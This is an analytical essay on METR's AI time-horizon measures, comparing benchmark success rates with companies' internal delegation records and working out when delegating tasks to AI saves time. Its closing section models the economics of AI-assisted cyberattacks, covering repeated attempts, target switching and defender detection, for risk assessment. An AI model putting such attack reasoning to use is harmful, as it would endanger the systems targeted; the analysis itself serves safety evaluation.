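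Designing evaluations is a large part of METR's work, so its staff are well placed to judge the results. But a count of zero is hard to interpret without knowing how they would have scored each other's proposals. Most first ideas in research are bad, even those of experts. The maintainers in the March study rejected almost a third of the human patches, and without that figure the AI patches would have looked worse than they were. The philosophy task is easier to interpret because it has a human comparison.

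The usual explanation for the weakness is how models are trained. Developers have made models better at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and an automatic check rewards the correct ones. This is harder when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's more creative tasks, told MIT Technology Review that the results did not surprise him.

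Models can do poorly on open-ended research even when a program can measure the result, so automatic checks are not the whole explanation. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which agents had to discover a new training technique as good as one from a recent paper that they had not seen. The techniques were measured by how much they improved performance. The agents' best efforts reached 15% of the improvement that the human researchers had achieved, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Part of the difficulty must therefore lie in finding a good idea. However, the test covers only one paper, and a published paper is a demanding comparison because researchers rarely publish the ideas that failed.

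### From tidy tasks to messy ones

Kwa and colleagues found that success rates in METR's original collection dropped by about 8 percentage points for each extra feature of messy work, which hints at the same weakness. Several of these features concern goals and feedback, such as instructions that don't explain how the work will be scored, or having no way to check an answer before submitting it.

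The penalty can't be extended to real research by multiplication. Writing a good research paper would have roughly 6 to 12 more of these features than METR's average task. At 8 points each, the success rate would be roughly 50 to 95 points lower than on an average task of the same length, which would take a model from 50% to about zero or well below it. A success rate can't be negative, so the effect must level off somewhere, but METR's data can't show where because none of its tasks is as messy as a research paper.

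Messiness and incomplete tests are separate problems, and their effects can add up. METR scored its messy tasks automatically, like the tidy ones, so the 8 points measure how much harder it is to pass the check and don't include work that passes but that a reviewer would reject. An 8-hour job with vague instructions and a demanding client could have both problems, and its success rate would then be lower than either kind of evidence suggests alone.

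The models' rate of improvement is more encouraging than their current performance. Kwa and colleagues found that success rates had risen about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, with no sign of a plateau. METR also thought in 2025 that agents might be improving at documentation and code quality as fast as at writing working code, though from a lower starting point. If that is right, models will eventually do the messy version of a task as reliably as they now do the tidy one. But even the messier half of METR's tasks is tidier than the work in most jobs, so its trend is only indirect evidence about work like designing evaluations.

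## Other fields, worker ratings and company records

Nearly all of METR's longer tasks involve software, and METR chose them partly because a program can score them. A success curve fitted to these tasks does not show whether human completion time predicts AI success in other fields, or in work that somebody needs done.

### Science questions, screens and coffee

In July 2025, METR looked for the same relationship in nine existing benchmarks, using scores others had published. The best models had 50% time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, contest mathematics and competitive programming, similar to the roughly 100 minutes on METR's own tasks. These horizons were doubling every two to six months. On visual computer use, where a model operates ordinary programs and websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, at one or two minutes. They were growing at a similar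 rate but lagged by about two years.

One cause was clumsiness. The paper on OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. A click takes a person about a second, so it adds almost nothing to a task's human completion time, but each click carried a serious risk of failure for the model. Clicking can't be the whole explanation, because models also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's structure instead of an image of it. Kwa gives a more extreme case in METR's January note, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

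Today's models are much stronger than those of 2025, so the horizons are out of date. They were also rough estimates. For contest mathematics, Kwa assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. For OSWorld, METR divided the lengths of human demonstrations by people's 72% success rate. Such choices could easily shift one field's horizon, but they probably can't explain a gap of 40 to 100 times. So success rates on 8-hour software tasks can't be used to predict success on 8-hour tasks in a field where models struggle with something people find trivial.

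### Video length and job prices

Sometimes longer tasks are barely harder for a model. METR left a benchmark out of its main comparison if, for more than half of the models, doubling the task length divided the odds of success by less than 1.28. On METR's own tasks, doubling the length divides the odds by about 1.8 on average.

Questions about videos failed this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolated from those two figures, its success rate would fall to 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions, counting only the footage relevant to the answer. The model's success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of that footage, with a 95% interval from a 2.1-point loss to a 0.3-point gain.

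A video's length can differ from the time a person needs to answer a question about it, though. A person can skip through an hour of footage and answer in a few minutes, and a question about a long video doesn't necessarily take more steps to answer. The result shows that video length is a bad substitute for human completion time, but it doesn't show whether human completion time itself would have predicted success.

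The SWE-Lancer result is more puzzling. The price of a freelance job did not predict o1's success, even though price should be a fair guide to the hours a job takes and the skills involved seem close to those in METR's own tasks. Kwa wrote in METR's January note that he still couldn't explain the result. Price may not follow hours that closely, since an urgent fix can pay well and take only an afternoon. Or hours may be a poor guide to difficulty on these jobs. Someone would have to time people doing the jobs to find out which.

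Human time can also stop being a useful predictor of AI success on a benchmark as models improve. On a set of graduate-level science questions, those that take people longer were clearly harder for GPT-4 Turbo but barely harder for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Once a model gets nearly everything right, its few remaining failures may come from problems unrelated to human time, such as wrong answer keys.

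### Workers as judges

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) uses thousands of evaluations in which workers rated language models' output on labour-market tasks, rather than automatic scores on software tasks. Output rated 7 or higher is considered acceptable and counts as a success. The paper fits the success rate against the logarithm of task duration, both for all the models together and for each one separately.

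The crashing wave in the title corresponds to a steep success curve, and the tide to a flat one. Suppose a model's 50% horizon grows from 2 hours to 8. On a steep curve, with b = 2, its success rate rises from 20% to 80% on 4-hour tasks, but by only about 5 points on half-hour tasks, which it already did well. On a very flat curve, with b = 0.2, the same growth in the horizon adds about 7 points at both lengths.

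Newer models had higher success rates than older ones on the same tasks, and the gains were similar in most families of jobs, which suggests broad progress across kinds of work. The gains still varied among tasks of similar length, and the researchers think differences in how the tasks are structured may explain this.

Inattentive judges could make the curve look flatter than it is. Suppose the true success rate falls from 80% on short tasks to 40% on long ones, but a fifth of the ratings come from judges who aren't paying attention and accept half of what they rate. The measured rates would be 74% and 42%, so a 40-point fall would look like a 32-point one. The researchers gave the judges four attention checks and repeated their analysis separately for those who failed none and those who failed exactly one.

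Even attentive workers could make the curve look too flat if they miss more faults in longer work. They can quickly see whether a short email is acceptable, but might need an hour to find a wrong assumption in a long market analysis. They also rate the work before anyone has used it, whereas METR's scoring programs at least run the code. These differences make it risky to compare the steepness of this curve with that of METR's curve.

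### OpenAI's own research work

The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how OpenAI measures AI agents' success rate on tasks its researchers actually give them. An AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and grouped the rest by the estimated time a human would take. A model may well have made these time estimates, since one did so in a separate OpenAI study of its coding agent Codex, covered in Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026).

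The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates from the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). A task counts as a success only if the agent completed it without anyone stepping in.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Task length roughly doubles from the first band to the second, and the odds of success fell by a factor of 2.0 in March and 1.6 in October, compared with 1.74 for the invented model from the first section. Success fell with length about as steeply in OpenAI's daily work as it does on METR's benchmark, although success rates were much lower than METR's recent horizons would suggest. Part of the slope could come from the time estimates, because the estimator might have assigned a longer human time to a task if it saw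 an agent struggle with it.

The type of work mattered more than its length. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. The difference was 54 points, compared with 11 between the two length bands in October. Monitoring may resemble the long videos, in that a person has to keep watching for hours without having many more problems to solve.

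Counting only successes without human intervention also lowers the figures considerably. In the September edition, OpenAI reports that over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. If that share still held in October, the unassisted 35% would be less than half of all successes, and agents would have completed more than 70% of these tasks with or without human help. A researcher might step in to rescue a failing run or merely to mention a preference, which is much weaker evidence that the agent needed help.

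*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also finds that some components of that work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the companies' data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, into METR 80% time horizons and compares them with the companies' internal horizons. For the same models, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons forecast in AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, are more than 110 times as long as either company's.

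Naam also gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

The 12-minute figure is plausible. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two October success rates, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. But the 80% horizon is sensitive to small changes in the success rates, because both are below 50%. If the rate in the longer band were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

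If OpenAI's horizon is 12 minutes in both of Naam's comparisons, the benchmark horizon for the same models is about 6.6 hours, or 33 times as long. With the steepness that best predicts METR's data, the benchmark's 50% horizon would then be about 34 hours, roughly 15 times OpenAI's 50% horizon. Comparing 50% horizons therefore reduces the ratio by more than half, and the success rates are closer still.

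| Human completion time | Implied benchmark curve | OpenAI's record, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 89% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 82% | 35% |

Agents succeeded about half as often as the benchmark implies, and that gap matters to anyone who would rely on the benchmark figure. The success curve is so flat that the same data can also be described as a horizon 33 times too long, which sounds very different.

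A stricter judge could account for most of the gap between the benchmark curve's success rates and OpenAI's. In METR's study, open-source maintainers found only about half of the patches that passed the tests good enough to accept. Halving the benchmark curve's success rates gives 45% and 41%, close to OpenAI's 46% and 35%. The match may be partly luck, since OpenAI used a classifier instead of maintainers and the patches in METR's study came from older models. Still, if reviewers rejected half of all passing work at every task length, no success rate could exceed 50%, so there would be no 80% horizon.

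Tasks that nobody could complete have a similar effect. Naam lists them among critics' objections. A researcher might ask an agent to analyse a file that no longer exists, or to reproduce a bug that was really a typing error. METR tries to remove such tasks from its benchmark, but they are part of ordinary work. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks at every length are impossible, and the invented model with an 8-hour horizon attempts them all. Its 50% horizon falls from 8 hours to about 5. Its 80% horizon falls from 85 minutes to 15, because succeeding at 80% of all tasks now means succeeding at 94% of the possible ones.

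The two sets of task times may also not be comparable. METR's times are for a skilled newcomer. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the company's code, its 3-hour tasks would take METR's contractors longer, and the true gap would be smaller than it looks. Messier tasks probably also explain part of the difference.

The extrapolation is also uncertain. Naam's 26.7-hour horizon depends on a conversion from a general index, and METR had hardly any tasks that long. The ratio for OpenAI is 133 with that horizon and 33 with estimates matched to the models in use, so the choice of models changes the ratio by a factor of four.

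Naam also claims that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The two length bands show a mixed picture over the longer period from March to October. On curves drawn through them, the 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes, but the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, a doubling time of about five months. That is not far from the 131 days on METR's TH1.1 tasks. The 80% horizon grew slowly because the curve became flatter, even though success rose in both bands. Two points per month are a weak basis for any trend, but they don't support the view that progress on real work has stalled.

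Naam is right that nobody should read an 80% benchmark horizon as the length of task a company can hand over to AI with 80% confidence. But the companies' data cover different tasks under different rules, so they don't show that the benchmark is wrong about what it was designed to measure.

### When staff choose the tasks

Researchers decide which tasks to give the agents, and using a different judge would not fix this weakness in the company records. The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks at OpenAI changed during the year, so the higher success rates could come from stronger models, better choices about what to delegate, or both.

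Suppose a team has 100 four-hour tasks. An agent succeeds at 70% of the 40 that suit it and at 10% of the other 60. If the team delegates everything, the success rate is 34%. A few months later, the team has learned which tasks suit the agent and delegates only those, so the success rate rises to 70% although the agent hasn't changed.

Selection can also hide progress. Suppose a better agent succeeds at 85% of the suitable tasks and 25% of the others, and the team is encouraged to start delegating everything again. The success rate drops from 70% to 49%, even though the new agent is better at both kinds of task. The September edition of OpenAI's report describes a similar shift, in which researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. Sorting tasks by length doesn't solve the problem, because people can choose easier or harder tasks within the same length band.

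So the rise from 13% to 35% on 4-to-8-hour tasks may overstate or understate how much the agents improved. The success rates themselves are also hard to interpret, because they cover only tasks that someone thought worth giving to an agent. The rate might be much lower on the tasks researchers kept for themselves.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes adds another kind of selection. If 30 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 30 are uncertain, the published success rate is 43%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Tasks with a clear outcome are probably also the easiest to check, and models tend to do best on tasks that are easy to check.

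Anthropic's measure avoids part of the problem by counting all of the company's AI research and development work, instead of only the delegated part. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of that work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with each task weighted by human working time. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The 26% is a share of the work, not a success rate. Claude also supplied some of the ratings.

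Benchmark tasks are selected too. Kwa writes in METR's January note that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. He adds that AI developers can train models on any kind of task that a program can score, so it is hard to build such tasks without overestimating how well models do real work.

A company could learn more by giving agents a random sample of all its incoming tasks, including those that look unsuitable, and having the usual reviewers judge the results without knowing who did the work. METR's November pilot instead gave everyone the same script to speed up, so nobody could assign the easier work to the better model.

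## Cost calculations: when a success rate makes delegation worthwhile

Suppose a task would take an employee 8 hours, and a model has a 50% success rate on tasks of that kind. Whether a manager should delegate the task to the model depends on how long it takes to hand over and check the work, and on what happens after a failure.

Let T be the hours a person needs for the task, d the hours needed to write the instructions and check the result, and p the model's success rate. If the check catches every failure and a person then does the task from scratch, the expected human time is

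d + (1 − p)T

If a person can do a task in T hours, delegating it adds d hours of overhead, and the person has to do the whole task when the model fails, then the expected time with delegation is d + (1 − p)T, where p is the model's success rate. Delegation saves time when this is less than T, which simplifies to p > d/T. For an 8-hour task with a 50% success rate and 1.5 hours of overhead, the expected time is 1.5 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.5 hours, a saving of 2.5 hours, and any success rate above 19% would save time. If the overhead is 4.5 hours, the expected time is 8.5 hours, so delegation loses half an hour on average, and the model would need a success rate above 56% to save time.

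T is how long the task would take the person who would otherwise do it. METR's times are for skilled newcomers, so an employee who knows the project might finish an "8-hour" task in 4 hours. With 1.5 hours of overhead, the break-even success rate would then be 38%, and a 50% success rate would save only half an hour on average.

Overhead matters most on short tasks. Kwa and colleagues report that when METR tested models on its own software, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to judge an AI's fix. At that average, the break-even success rate is 70% for a fix a maintainer could write in 5 minutes and under 2% for one that would take 4 hours. The actual gap is smaller because easier fixes were generally quicker to judge.

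The model's fee also raises the break-even success rate. Kwa and colleagues compared the cost of runs with an engineer's pay of about $144 an hour, and more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what the engineer would have been paid for the same task. A fee of a tenth of the engineer's pay adds 10 percentage points to the break-even rate. Those prices are from 2025, and failed runs may have cost more.

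### OpenAI's calculation for office work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) applied this formula to 220 tasks from OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, which covers 44 occupations. Professionals reported task times averaging 404 minutes. For the checking time, the paper used the time expert graders spent on a task, which averaged 109 minutes. It added the model's working time, about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5. In place of a success rate, it used the win rate, which is how often graders preferred the model's work to a professional's without being told which was which.

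| Model | Win rate | Speed-up, ignoring human work | Speed-up, one attempt | Speed-up, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The break-even win rate is about 28%. GPT-4o is well below it and would add an hour to each task, while GPT-5 would save 44 minutes. OpenAI's widely reported figure of "roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper" corresponds to the third column. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) cautions that this figure leaves out the human work that real use requires.

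The last column assumes that the user keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, and that every attempt has the same chance of success. METR's repeated runs suggest that the chance falls after a failure. In the mixed model from the section on repeated runs, it drops to 17% after one failure, which is below the 28% break-even rate, so a second attempt would waste time. However, Patwardhan and colleagues think their formula underestimates the models, because a professional would improve the instructions after a failure and get faster at reviewing.

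A win is also a demanding pass threshold, since two equally good professionals would each win only half of their comparisons. When other experts rated the GPT-5 work that had lost, they most often called it "acceptable but subpar", and they rated about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic. If only the bad or catastrophic work counted as a failure, GPT-5's success rate would be about 82%, and its speed-up on one attempt would be about 2.2 instead of 1.12.

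The calculation leaves out the time needed to write the instructions, which were unusually complete in GDPval. GPT-5 did worse in a separate test with instructions cut to 42% of their original length on average. If writing the full instructions took an hour, GPT-5's saving of 44 minutes would become a loss of 16 minutes. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the time companies spend reviewing their own employees' work.

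### When failed work needs only a repair

People usually repair a nearly finished report rather than start again. If a person can repair a failed attempt in r hours, the expected time is d + (1 − p)r, where d is the overhead of delegating and p is the success rate. With 1.5 hours of overhead and 2 hours of repair, the 8-hour task takes 2.5 hours on average at a 50% success rate. With 4.5 hours of overhead it takes 5.5 hours, so delegation saves time even though it would lose time if failed attempts had to be redone from scratch. In the first case, even a model that failed every time would be worth using, since checking and repair would take only 3.5 hours.

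Two hours may be optimistic. METR roughly estimates that repairing code that failed its tests takes about 60% of the original work. That would be 5 hours here and would bring the expected time to 4 hours.

Repair time can also be used to assign partial credit. An attempt that leaves 2 of the 8 hours to do has saved 75% of the work, so it gets 0.75 credit. If half of the attempts get full credit and half get 0.75, the average is 0.875, or 7 hours saved per attempt before overhead. Delegation then saves time whenever the average credit is above d/T. An ordinary graded score can replace p in this way only if it reflects the hours of work saved.

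*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows how much the GDPval result depends on repair time. GPT-5's speed-up is 1.12 if a person must redo every failed attempt from scratch, and 3.56 if repairs take no time. Even a perfect model working at GPT-5's speed would only reach 3.56, because someone would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each piece of work.

### Failures that nobody notices

The calculations so far assume that the check catches every failure. Suppose instead that it catches a share s, and that each failure it misses costs C hours later on. If a person redoes the failures that the check catches, the expected cost is

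d + (1 − p)(sT + (1 − s)C)

The table gives the break-even success rate for the 8-hour task with 1.5 hours of overhead.

| Cost of a missed failure | Check catches 90% of failures | Check catches 99% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 62% | 27% |
| 1,000 hours | 94% | 64% |
| 4,000 hours | 98% | 86% |

A task in the bottom left cell, such as a change to a payroll system whose errors surface months later, can need the 98% success rate mentioned in METR's January note. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* claims more broadly that real-world tasks often require success rates of 95% or higher. That is true of tasks with expensive hidden failures, but not of tasks that are quick to check. If a test suite can reliably show in 15 minutes whether an 8-hour program works, delegation saves time at any success rate above 3%.

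People also make serious mistakes. If an employee's own work had an unnoticed 4,000-hour failure one time in a hundred, the 98% in the table would drop to about 90%. The calculation should therefore count only the extra failures that get through with AI compared to without it. Lijo divides the time saved per task by these extra failures to find the loss per failure at which delegation stops being worthwhile.

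Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who chose a consulting task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but made 0.245 more errors, so using GPT-4 saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

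How carefully to check depends on the failure rate too. In Lijo's theoretical model, a reviewer takes 5 minutes on average to find a fault, a fault found in review takes 10 minutes to repair, and a missed fault leads to 10 hours of lost time. With these figures, checking is worthwhile if the AI fails at least 0.85% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.85%, a user would have to check 352 pieces of the same kind of work and find no faults.

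Trusting a success rate too much can lose more time than it saves. Lijo had an AI reviewer check 40 financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when its instructions gave the true error rate. When they gave a rate of 3%, it skipped checking in 29 of the 40 cases, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the time values set in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes per brief to errors. The experiment did not test people, but a manager who applies a benchmark success rate to messier work could make the same mistake.

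### Which horizon matters for delegation

The longest task worth delegating is the one at which the success curve falls to the break-even rate, which is rarely the 50% horizon. The invented model from the first section has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a steepness of 0.8. If overhead is always 28% of the human completion time, as in GDPval, and the check catches every failure, the model is worth trying on tasks of up to about 26 hours. If overhead is 56%, the limit is just under 6 hours. For work that needs a 98% success rate, the limit is less than 4 minutes.

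Kwa argues in the January note that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. Suppose the invented model's horizon grows from 8 hours to 16. Its success rate on 8-hour tasks rises from 50% to 64%, and with 1.5 hours of overhead the average saving grows by about 40%, from 2.5 hours to 3.6. With the same overhead, even a 100% success rate would save only 6.5 hours per task.

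Kwa's own reason is that the remaining failures get harder to fix. A stronger model may need human help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complex. If 10 interventions of 30 minutes become 5 of 50 minutes, human time falls only from 300 minutes to 250.

Near the break-even point, doubling the time horizon can more than double the time saved. With 3.5 hours of overhead, the invented model saves half an hour per 8-hour task before its horizon doubles and about 1.6 hours afterwards. The time horizon alone is therefore not enough to predict how much faster a team will work. According to Kwa, that would require measuring how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking and doing parts of the work themselves, for example from screen recordings.

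### Why METR uses 50%

METR says it reports a 50% horizon for measurement reasons. Kwa and colleagues explain that measuring a horizon at any success rate requires many tasks that the model passes at about that rate. This is impractical at very high rates, for the same reasons that rule out a 99% horizon.

The 50% point on the logistic curve is easier to estimate than points at higher success rates because a run gives the most information about the curve's position when its result is hardest to predict. One run on a task with a 50% chance of success gives about as much information as 25 runs on tasks with a 99% chance.

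METR also wanted to measure a trend, and the choice of success rate barely affected it. In the 2025 paper, 50% horizons doubled every 207 days and 80% horizons every 204 days. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, although it can't measure them. None of these reasons implies that a 50% success rate is good enough for delegation.

### The same 50% in a risk assessment

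Rein told AXRP that METR focuses on software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research partly because the threats it worries about most depend on those abilities. For some of these threats, a 50% success rate is already high.

An attacker trying to break into computer systems doesn't have to repair failed attempts or do the work by hand afterwards. An attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success times the gain exceeds its cost. If an attempt costs $100 and a success brings in $100,000, the break-even success rate is 0.1%. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 50% success rate has a 97% chance of at least one success in five tries, and one with a 5% success rate has a 95% chance in 59 tries.

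Repeated runs on the same task often end the same way, so attempts on one target are not fully independent. This protects a particular target, but it helps less when an attacker can choose among many. An attacker whose model always succeeds against a third of targets can move on to another target after each failure.

Kwa and colleagues write that they can't rule out that an AI able to do month-long tasks, even at 50% reliability, could transform society and might be capable of catastrophic harm. Some harmful projects do need high reliability, though. Suppose each failed attempt has a 20% chance of alerting a defender who then stops the attacker for good. An attacker using a model that succeeds on 50% of attempts has an 83% chance of eventually succeeding, compared with 21% for a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts.

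Where failed attempts use few resources and go unpunished, a risk assessor may care more about the 5% horizon than the 50% one. The invented model's 5% horizon is more than 300 hours, but that figure is extrapolated to ten times the length of the longest tasks in TH1.1. METR's older task collections therefore can't measure the horizon that matters most for this kind of risk.
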